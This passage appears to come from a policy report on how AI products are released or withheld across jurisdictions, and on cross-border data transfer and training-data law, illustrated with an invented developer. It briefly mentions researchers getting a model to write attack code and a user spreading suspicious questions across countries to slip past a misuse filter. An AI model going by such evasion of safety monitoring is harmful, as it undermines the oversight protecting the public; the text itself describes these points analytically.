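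Finally, the product must be costly to split, or a company can make one version for the EU and another for everyone else. AI models are cheap to split in some ways and very expensive in others. Blocking a feature for European users takes a location check and perhaps a few weeks of engineering, but retraining a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Tarnwell's model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, a second training run would take about 83 million chip-hours and cost $250 million, not counting staff or failed experiments.

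The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules about how a company trains and tests a model. If Tarnwell obeys European publishers' opt-outs when it collects training data, it is unlikely to train a second model that ignores them. If it tests whether the model can help users with pathogens, the result also applies in Brazil. The effect should be weakest for rules about features, labels and paperwork, which Tarnwell can confine to Europe.

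The evidence so far is mixed on whether the AI Act changes products outside Europe. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined almost 3,000 companies and found that nearly half of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But the Act can also apply to companies based elsewhere, so some of them may cite it because they have to, and citing a law doesn't show that a company changed its product outside Europe. The article also notes that some companies responded to earlier EU digital rules with Europe-only versions, as one would expect for a product that is easy to split by region.

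Legislatures have shown less interest in copying the Act. CEPA, a think tank, found that Peru was the main imitator and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. *AI regulation*, an academic article that models the rivalry between governments, predicts that neither the EU nor the United States will manage to impose its rules on the rest of the world, because other countries have too much at stake. That prediction is about governments, so companies can still adopt European testing practices on their own, and the cost of retraining gives them a reason to.

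### Products that reached the EU late

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not to users in the EU until July. Between the two launches, Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received the assessment of risks to people's data that it needed. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025.

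In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Text-only models would still be available there. That September, Meta wrote the exclusion into the licence for Llama 3.2. Anyone can copy a model once it is available for download, so the exclusion relied more on the licence than on a technical barrier.

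Apple has withheld AI features from the EU at least three times. In June 2024 it announced that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, would not launch on iPhones there that year, and EU users got it in spring 2025. In September 2025 it held back Live Translation, which translates speech through AirPods, and EU users had to wait until the end of that year. The most recent case is Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. On 8 June 2026 Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads with that year's software, although they would on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. They would also miss it on the Apple Watch, which depends on the phone. Stan (2026) pointed out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date, unlike in 2024. China won't get Siri AI either, according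 to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*.

Apple blamed all three delays on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Google's obstacle was privacy law. The AI Act's duties for models began only in August 2025, so they can't have been what blocked releases before then. Weakening the Act would not bring Siri AI to European iPhones either.

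### Lists of countries, and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Archived copies show when a country was added or removed, but the lists don't include reasons. A country may be missing because of local law, US sanctions or the company's own policy, or because the company hasn't launched there yet. Anthropic's Claude app, for example, didn't open in Europe until May 2024, ten months after it opened in the United States and Britain.

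A company in Beijing can get around a location check by using Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or co-operate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help develop their own models. No law required the ban. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the rule works, because ownership can be hard to trace and resellers can hide the final customer.

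Nationality is even harder to check than location. The US order of 12 June 2026 restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to verify in real time, so the company cut off everyone. Under a location rule, a French engineer in San Francisco could have kept using both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to vary a product by users' nationality, and might make governments more willing to demand it.

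The order also shows that a release decision can be undone within days. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in that result. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

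### Who got Claude Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the general public in every country, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

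This made the choice of countries a security question, because a bank without access has to wait for others to find its flaws. The first 50 or so partners were mostly American. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model. In mid-April, Anthropic planned to bring it to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank then demanded access too, according to The Next Web.

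On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and it estimates that in most cases an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement doesn't name the countries. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, listed 14, all friendly to the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. The list shows where the organisations are based, which doesn't mean that those countries' governments could use the model.

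Ten days later the export order interrupted access to the newer Mythos 5. Some early partners, including the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the older preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic began by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations, with government approval on 26 June. On 30 June it was still co-ordinating with the government over access for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

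The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest. Anthropic offered it access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Constantin writes that the June order cut ENISA off, but an ENISA official had said earlier that month that the agency had no active access, so it probably lost only an offer. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

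OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its 3 September release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since Mythos was never generally available. OpenAI's specialised security model GPT-5.5-Cyber is a closer match, and the Commission reportedly received it in May, while Anthropic was still negotiating.

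### Forced by law, or used as pressure?

A company that withholds a product usually says the law forced it to. An outsider can start by checking whether the law bans the product or sets a condition for selling it. If the law bans it, the company's claim is hard to dispute. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, by contrast, Apple may offer Siri AI on European iPhones on the condition that it gives competing assistants equal access to the phone.

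Apple said it was unable to ship Siri AI in the European Union. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stops Apple from introducing new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Both statements are defensible, because the law allows Siri AI but not on the terms Apple wanted.

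The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's, and Apple withheld Siri AI from almost exactly the designated systems. The DMA is therefore probably the reason, rather than, say, privacy law, which also applies to Macs. But Apple could still be bargaining, since a company that wanted to put pressure on the DMA's enforcers would withhold it from the same devices.

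Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same functions as Siri AI, and planned to introduce it over the 18 months after launch. Apple says it worries that attackers could hijack an assistant with such access to steal passwords or alter files. That danger is real, and it applies to Siri AI too, though Apple controls the safeguards there. Regnier called the plan a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no rival would have an equal chance of being chosen. The central question is whether the engineering needs 18 months or Apple wants a head start. Apple's development schedule and its written proposals to the Commission would largely settle it.

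Apple has a motive to bargain. In September 2025 it published a statement on the DMA's effects on EU users and asked the Commission to repeal the law. The US government has also been pressing the EU on the subject. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that in April 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, attributed "90 percent of issues" in co-operation with the EU on AI to the DMA. The same article argues that pressure from companies and Washington contributed to the EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules, though how much is unclear. After seeing that delay, a company might reasonably expect to gain concessions by holding out.

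*Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considers the Siri delay a way to pressure the Commission and expected it to last about five more months at best. This is informed opinion rather than evidence from inside Apple, and how the delay ends may be better evidence of the reason for it. If Apple opens the iPhone to rivals and then launches, the condition in the law was probably what held it up. If the Commission gives way first, holding out will have worked, whatever Apple intended. Even this test is imperfect, because Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones in 2025 with the DMA still in force, which fits both a lengthy legal review and a failed threat.

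The wait for Mythos is also hard to explain. The confirmation on 10 September came 104 days after the meeting on 29 May, and US export controls were in force for only 18 of those days. Agence Europe reported that some of the remaining time went on the European side's arrangements for secure access, and Heise reported that the two sides also disagreed over how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems. The US government was reportedly reluctant to see powerful models go abroad, so its influence may have continued after the export controls ended.

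European pressure may have shortened the wait. Thirty members of the European Parliament had called for access in May, and Regnier had said that the Commission would "ensure to receive" it, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, as IAPP reported. ENISA got access 39 days after those powers began. The Commission hasn't said whether the powers led to the access, and the dates alone can't show that they did.

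## Moving personal data between countries

A country may allow a model but restrict where people's conversations with it can be sent. When a nurse in Lyon types a question into Tarnwell's chatbot, the prompt goes to Washington. Tarnwell keeps a log for a while to fix faults and catch misuse. A filter scans the logs and passes a few to human reviewers. If the nurse reports a problem, a support worker in Manila may open the same conversation.

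Any of these steps can count as sending personal data abroad, even the last one, where nobody copies a file. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data had EU-level protection there. TikTok appealed. Deleting names from chat logs doesn't reliably solve the problem, because people can describe themselves and others in ways that identify them, such as "the only midwife on the island."

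The EU, China and the United States restrict exports of personal data for different reasons, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* shows. The EU is protecting an individual right, China is mainly concerned with state security and control over data, and the United States wants to keep sensitive data about Americans away from a few hostile governments.

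### The EU: protection has to follow the data

The transfer rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, apply however few people's data is sent. Sending one patient's letter to Washington requires a transfer mechanism, just as sending a million letters would.

The simplest mechanism is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without further authorisation. Japan, South Korea and the UK each have one. The standard is hard to meet, and the Future of Privacy Forum criticises the approval process as slow and opaque. It notes that some countries with an adequacy decision have also joined a group building a more flexible system, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules.

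Without an adequacy decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses, a contract whose text the Commission wrote. The sender and the recipient sign it without changing the protections. The recipient promises, among other things, to keep the data secure and to challenge government demands for it that appear unlawful. People whose data is transferred can enforce many of these promises themselves.

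A contract doesn't bind a foreign government, however, so the sender also has to carry out a transfer assessment. The sender lists the data and where it will go, then examines what access the authorities there have and whether they could override the contract in practice. If they could, the sender must add safeguards that fix the problem or not send the data. For stored files, the usual safeguard is encryption with a key that stays in Europe. This helps little with a chatbot, because the model has to process the prompt unencrypted to answer it. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, said it could not envisage an effective technical safeguard for this kind of processing where the foreign state's powers go too far.

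Transfer mechanisms apply when an organisation sends the data. In the EDPB's interpretation, a private person who types into an American website is not making a "transfer" in the legal sense, although the GDPR can still apply to the website. If a French hospital sends the same text through its own software, the hospital needs a transfer mechanism.

The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is 4% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for Tarnwell, which is more than it could be fined under the AI Act's rules for models. An outsider can check a company's privacy notice, which must state that data leaves the EU and by which mechanism. Companies rarely publish their transfer assessments, so it is much harder to tell whether a company did one properly.

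### China: the state decides what may leave

Chinese law has three main routes for exporting personal data, and the choice depends largely on how many people the data concerns. The strictest is a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The second is a standard contract, which the company signs with the foreign recipient and files with the provincial authority. The third is certification by an approved body, which has been fully available since January 2026. *China Releases Certification Measures for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (Zhou, 2025) recommends the contract for occasional, low-risk transfers and certification for frequent ones, because the certificate lasts three years and covers a company's whole data protection system.

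The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set the thresholds by the number of people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. The threshold is much lower for sensitive data, such as health records and financial accounts.

| People since 1 January | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive personal data |
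|---|---|---|
| **Under 10,000** | None of the three routes | Contract or certification |
| **10,000 to 100,000** | None of the three routes | Security assessment |
| **100,000 to 1 million** | Contract or certification | Security assessment |
| **1 million or more** | Security assessment | Security assessment |

In China, operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any personal data, unless an exemption applies. Anyone exporting "important data", which the authorities define by its significance to the state, also needs one. A company may assume that its data is not important until the authorities notify it or publish a list. Exemptions cover exports needed to fulfil a contract with the person, such as a hotel booking, and foreign data that only passes through China. For example, if a developer sends German chat logs to a labelling firm in Chengdu, the firm can send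 them back without using any of the three export routes, provided it adds no Chinese personal data.

China has relaxed some of these rules while enforcing the rest more actively. Free-trade zones may publish a "negative list" of data that still needs one of the export routes, and companies in the zone can export everything else freely. Shanghai expanded its scheme in May 2026, which made compliance easier for foreign companies, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). But in September 2025 the authorities penalised the fashion company Dior for sending personal data to its French parent without approval. In July 2026 they fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for illegal exports, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026) describes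 a draft rule, proposed a month later, that companies holding personal data on a large scale should register and set up an oversight committee.

The Dior case appears in Cory's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Cory, a trade adviser, sharply criticizes the Chinese system and argues that its obligations "run one way". Companies must classify their data, keep some of it in China and ask permission to export it, while no independent court can review the state's access. EU law also gives governments access to data for security purposes, but people can challenge that access in court.

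### The United States: named countries and bulk data

The United States long opposed controls on data transfers and still has no general federal privacy law. In December 2024, however, the Justice Department issued a rule to stop six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) from obtaining Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The main restrictions took effect in April 2025.

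The rule applies once a company's dealings over 12 months involve data on more than a certain number of Americans. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 people for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, 1,000 devices for precise location, 10,000 people for health or financial data, and 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a device number together with an email address. Unlike the GDPR, the rule covers anonymised data. It also covers encrypted data.

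Above the threshold, a company may not sell the data to anyone in the six countries, to companies based there, or to companies at least half owned by such companies. It may hire staff or suppliers there only if it meets security requirements from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which mostly require keeping the data unreadable to those staff and suppliers. A company that sells bulk data to a buyer in any other country must contractually bar the buyer from passing it on to any of the six. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

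A company can therefore send a million Americans' health records to Germany without breaching this rule, but may need to deny even one contractor in Beijing access to them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some scholars doubt the rule will have its intended benefits.

### India, and laws that keep data at home

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows personal data to go to any country that the government has not restricted. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025, which gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties. The rules also let the government bar the largest handlers of personal data from exporting categories it specifies. Such a ban would be data localisation, a legal duty to keep certain data inside a country. India's central bank has required this for payment data since 2018.

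Localisation is now common for particular kinds of data. The consultancy Cullen International compared 14 jurisdictions in 2026, including India, China, the EU and the United States. Nine had special rules on exporting banking or financial data, and eight had adopted or were proposing them for health data. Not all of these rules ban exports. Most of the jurisdictions also restrict exports of personal data in general unless the company uses an approved safeguard, such as consent or a standard contract.

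A developer can't avoid this by relying on adequacy decisions. Cullen International found only five jurisdictions with a working adequacy system. Another four provide for one in law but have not yet recognised any country. Australia and Canada give companies more freedom to choose safeguards.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Data Privacy Framework is the main route for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. An American company joins by publicly promising to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against it if it breaks the promise. The European Commission's adequacy decision covers only companies that have joined. There were more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, all named on a public list.

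The framework is the third of its kind. The Commission accepted the first, Safe Harbour, in 2000, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015. The court struck down the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought both cases. The court's main reasons were US surveillance law and the lack of a court where Europeans could challenge it, as Schrems's organisation, noyb, explains in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026).

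President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance and led to the creation of a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission based its new adequacy decision of July 2023 on these changes. Despite its name, the court is part of the US Justice Department, and a later president could revoke the order.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's July 2023 decision. He argued that the Review Court was not independent and that US agencies could collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. According to *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a summary from Malta's privacy regulator (IDPC), the court found US protection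 adequate on the date the Commission adopted the decision. The judgment therefore doesn't cover later changes.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the Review Court: how its judges are appointed and dismissed, and whether a body based on an executive order counts as a tribunal "established by law". The other two concern the lack of prior approval for bulk collection and the president's power to secretly add to the purposes for which it is permitted. All four deal with surveillance, so even a complete win for the Commission might not settle the next dispute, over the FTC.

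In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without giving any of the reasons the law required. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the FTC exercises executive power and that the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. The European Commission had relied on the FTC for this, and its adequacy decision cites the protection from dismissal that the Supreme Court has abolished.

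The day after the ruling, noyb asked the Commission to plan an orderly repeal of the framework. In its letter, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), noyb argues that a change of president won't solve the problem, because EU treaties require independent oversight, which the US constitution, as the court now reads it, forbids. It adds that the Review Court, like the FTC, can't be independent, because if Congress can't create an independent executive body, a presidential order can't either.

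The last step is open to dispute. The IAPP opinion article *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* rejects it. The Supreme Court said it was not deciding whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary from dismissal, so the Review Court could survive, though noyb denies that it is a court at all. The argument about the FTC is stronger. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published an analysis concluding that the president's power to dismiss commissioners is enough to rule out oversight comparable to the European standard, even if they can still refuse his direct orders.

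Consumer groups from both sides of the Atlantic wrote to the Commission on 9 July. The EDPB followed on 31 July with a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), in which the board's chair asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the framework. The chair did not say that the framework has become unlawful, but the letter carries more weight than noyb's because the board represents the regulators who enforce the GDPR.

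Officials gave their most detailed public reply at a conference in November, reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, saw no practical impact because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Greenstein added that few complaints reach the FTC anyway, since they go first to the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely agreed but said the assessment was continuing.

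The legal objection is that a president could now dismiss FTC commissioners for acting against a favoured company. Greenstein's answer doesn't meet this objection. The FTC's power to act isn't disputed, and the absence of such a case so far doesn't restore the commissioners' independence.

Schrems told the IAPP in August that a new challenge was being drafted. noyb had threatened in the summer to sue within weeks, but by 19 November it had not filed the challenge. The framework remains valid until the Commission repeals it or a court annuls it, so Tarnwell can still use it.

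### What would still work if the framework fell

Klingvall pointed out that the ruling leaves the GDPR's other transfer mechanisms in place. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules, which a regulator approves for transfers within one corporate group. The GDPR also provides for codes of conduct and certification. These mechanisms depend on other institutions for oversight, so the FTC's independence matters much less for them.

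Whether companies could rely on the clauses would depend on why the framework ended. If the Court of Justice objected only to the FTC, a company could switch to the clauses. If it found that US surveillance law still gives Europeans too little protection, the clauses would be open to challenge too, because every transfer assessment would have to address the same law. After the court struck down Privacy Shield, Meta switched to the clauses, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined it €1.2 billion because the clauses didn't make up for the gaps in US law.

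It makes sense for Tarnwell to sign the clauses and complete an assessment now, while the framework is valid, as Mondaq's *The General Court Upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* also advises companies to do. This fallback would protect Tarnwell against a ruling on the FTC, but perhaps not against one on surveillance. After a surveillance ruling, Tarnwell might have to process European conversations in Europe.

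### One pool of chat logs

Tarnwell's safety team wants to put suspicious conversations from the EU, China and the United States into one pool in Washington. Someone trying to build a weapon might spread their questions across accounts in several countries, and reviewers who see only one country's logs could miss the pattern.

Suppose Tarnwell now serves Europe through a subsidiary in Dublin and China through a partner company in Shanghai. Its filter flags one daily user in a thousand, or 40,000 people a day in the EU, 6,000 in California and 1,000 in China. For simplicity, we assume the filter flags different people every day and leave out the other American states.

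The Dublin subsidiary can export the European logs under the Data Privacy Framework if Tarnwell has joined, or under standard contractual clauses with a transfer assessment. The options are the same however many people the logs cover, but the GDPR also requires companies to use no more data than they need. Tarnwell will therefore find it easier to justify exporting the flagged conversations than those of all 40 million daily users.

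Tarnwell can export the Chinese logs only with more paperwork, and perhaps not at all. At 1,000 people a day, the logs would cover 365,000 people a year, which would normally require a standard contract or certification. But if 3% of the conversations contain sensitive data, that adds up to 30 people a day, and the number of people whose sensitive data is exported passes 10,000 on 30 November. The transfer then needs a security assessment, and the authorities may refuse approval. Tarnwell can't avoid this by splitting the exports into smaller batches, because the certification rules forbid that. It should apply for the assessment before it sends anything.

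The Californian logs are already in the United States, so the Justice Department's rule doesn't prevent Tarnwell from pooling them, but it does restrict who can read them. If 5% of the flagged conversations contain health data, the pool gains health data on 300 Californians a day and passes the threshold of 10,000 people on the 34th day. After that, the Shanghai partner could still add Chinese logs to the pool, but its staff could not open the American ones in readable form. Access from Shanghai to the European logs would need its own transfer mechanism and assessment, and TikTok's fine shows how hard such access is to justify.

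If the Chinese authorities refuse the export, Tarnwell could run its filter in Shanghai and send only findings to Washington, such as a count of attempts or a description of a new way around the safeguards. Findings without personal or important data face far fewer restrictions. But the team could no longer link one person's accounts across countries, and the partner could study the filter for weaknesses.

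The points above concern moving the logs for safety monitoring. Training a model on the logs needs its own legal basis, and so does giving them to a foreign government after an incident.

### What data residency does and does not solve

A hospital in Lyon may ask Tarnwell for data residency, a contractual promise to store or process its data in a chosen region. OpenAI has offered European residency to some business customers since February 2025. Residency can satisfy a localisation law, and it reduces the number of transfers that need a mechanism.

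If the contract promises only storage in Europe, the prompt may still go to Washington for the model to answer. If it promises processing in Europe as well, the hospital should check whether that covers safety logs and support. A reviewer in Seattle who opens a conversation stored in Frankfurt is still receiving data from Europe. For the pool, Tarnwell therefore has to exclude the hospital's logs, review them in Europe, or write an exception into the contract. An outsider can read a provider's standard terms but usually can't see where its servers send the data, so an independent audit of access records would be better evidence than the terms.

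A provider's home government can still demand data that is stored in another country. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the server is. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement, and the executive said under oath that he could not.

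### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular worldwide in January 2025. According to its privacy policy, it stored users' data in China. On 28 January Italy's privacy regulator asked the companies behind it what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it on servers in China. They had 20 days to reply but answered almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the regulator called the answer "completely insufficient" and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

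The companies' argument was weak, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But an order against a company with no Italian office is hard to enforce, and the regulator relied heavily on app stores to make its order effective.

South Korea got further with DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025 on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent, and that the content of their prompts had gone to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts. The commission recommended that it have the prompts it had already sent deleted and establish a legal basis for its transfers.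 Downloads resumed at the end of April.

The Korean case had more effect on what happened to the data, largely because DeepSeek co-operated. It had appointed a Korean representative and acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. A developer that transfers data unlawfully can lose a model as well as being fined. In another case, the Korean commission ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy AI models containing personal data that had gone to China unlawfully, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

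### Does localisation protect people?

One argument against localisation is that it reduces trade. In a 2021 study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Cory and Luke Dascoli estimated that a one-point rise on their index of data restrictions cuts a country's trade output by 7% over five years. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, which would save money if governments lifted the restrictions. Cory now works for Crowell Global Advisors, which advises companies on trade. The effect of data restrictions is also hard to isolate, because countries that restrict data often restrict trade in other ways.

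Critics also argue that localisation makes data less secure. In 2022 Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared localisation with a widely used international security standard and concluded that it would interfere with 13 of the standard's 14 groups of controls, for instance by preventing a company from monitoring all its systems together. Swire also worked for a law firm, Alston & Bird. They analysed what localisation would disrupt and did not count actual breaches, but Tarnwell's pool shows that the problem is real. If its filter raises an alarm after 20 suspicious questions, an attacker who asks ten in each of three countries will set it off if the data is pooled, but not if each country's data is kept separate.

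Governments make the opposite case. In 2018 an Indian expert committee led by a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, recommended keeping copies of personal data in India. It argued that this would help the authorities enforce the law, reduce dependence on undersea cables, support an Indian AI industry and make foreign surveillance harder. The government that appointed the committee would have gained easier access to the data, so this source has an interest too.

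The argument about enforcement is the most convincing of these. Italy could order DeepSeek to stop but had no practical way to inspect or delete the data already in China. Cory opposes localisation, but the testimony supplies another argument for restricting data exports. If Chinese law always lets the state compel a company to hand over data, as Cory says, no contract with that company can protect the data once it is in China. Many Europeans make a similar but milder complaint about the United States.

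That argument supports restricting data exports to particular countries more than it supports keeping all data in the country. Barring an Indian company from sending data to Germany does little to protect Indians from China. Storing data on a local server doesn't help much either if a foreign company runs the server, since that company's government can still pressure it.

Localisation can also make people's data easier for their own government to obtain. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou, to comply with Chinese law, and began storing the encryption keys in China as well. Chinese authorities who wanted the contents of an account could then use their own legal system, whereas before they had to go through the American one.

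## Training on personal and copyrighted data under different laws

Tarnwell may be allowed to keep European chat logs in Washington to catch misuse, but it needs a separate legal basis to train a model on them. It also needs a legal basis to use personal details in the text it copies from the web. That text is subject to both privacy law, which determines whether a company may use information about a person, and copyright law, which determines whether it may copy somebody's work. Public debate often confuses the two, but Tarnwell has to comply with both. For example, a newspaper that licenses its archive to Tarnwell can't waive the privacy rights of the people in its articles.

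In an invented example, a woman writes on a public forum, "My brother Piotr Zielak is home after his second stroke, and I wrote this for him," and adds a twelve-line poem. The name and the health remark are about her brother, who posted nothing and may not know the post exists. She owns the copyright in the poem.

### Legitimate interest under the GDPR

No company can get consent from everyone mentioned on the web, so developers in the EU usually rely on another legal basis in the GDPR, "legitimate interest". To use it, a company has to pass all three steps of a test.

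The company first needs a lawful, clearly described and real interest, such as building a chatbot. A vague hope of future products is not enough. Using the data must also be necessary, meaning no less intrusive method would work as well. Tarnwell fails this step if its model would be just as good with names removed from forum posts. Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, taking into account how they could reasonably expect their data to be used.

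The brother's case is difficult at this last step. He has no relationship with Tarnwell, and a chatbot that repeated the remark could reveal his strokes to an employer. But Tarnwell has no interest in him personally, and it can reduce the risk by filtering out names that appear near medical terms.

The EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can justify training AI on personal data, but it did not approve any particular company's practice. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at Ireland's request. It said regulators should consider, for example, whether the data was public, where it came from, and whether people knew it was online. Safeguards beyond what the law requires, such as a chance to object before training starts, can tip the balance in the company's favour.

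Meta tested this in 2025, when it began training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, after notifying them and giving them a form to object. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, and the court refused in May 2025 after a summary review. That ruling is less helpful for scraped data because Meta could notify its own users, whereas Tarnwell cannot contact the brother, so he won't know he can object.

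The GDPR also bans the use of sensitive data, including health data, unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but not a sister's remark about someone's health. A crawler that copies billions of pages will inevitably pick up such remarks. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) points out that a strict reading of the ban would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

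### When the model itself is personal data

A model is made of numbers, with no readable copy of the forum post, but it can sometimes reproduce text from its training data. In July 2024 Hamburg's privacy regulator argued that large language models do not store personal data. The EDPB rejected that as a general rule in its opinion. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from the model itself or that a user could obtain it through prompts, even by accident. The company has to document this, for instance with the results of attempts to extract data.

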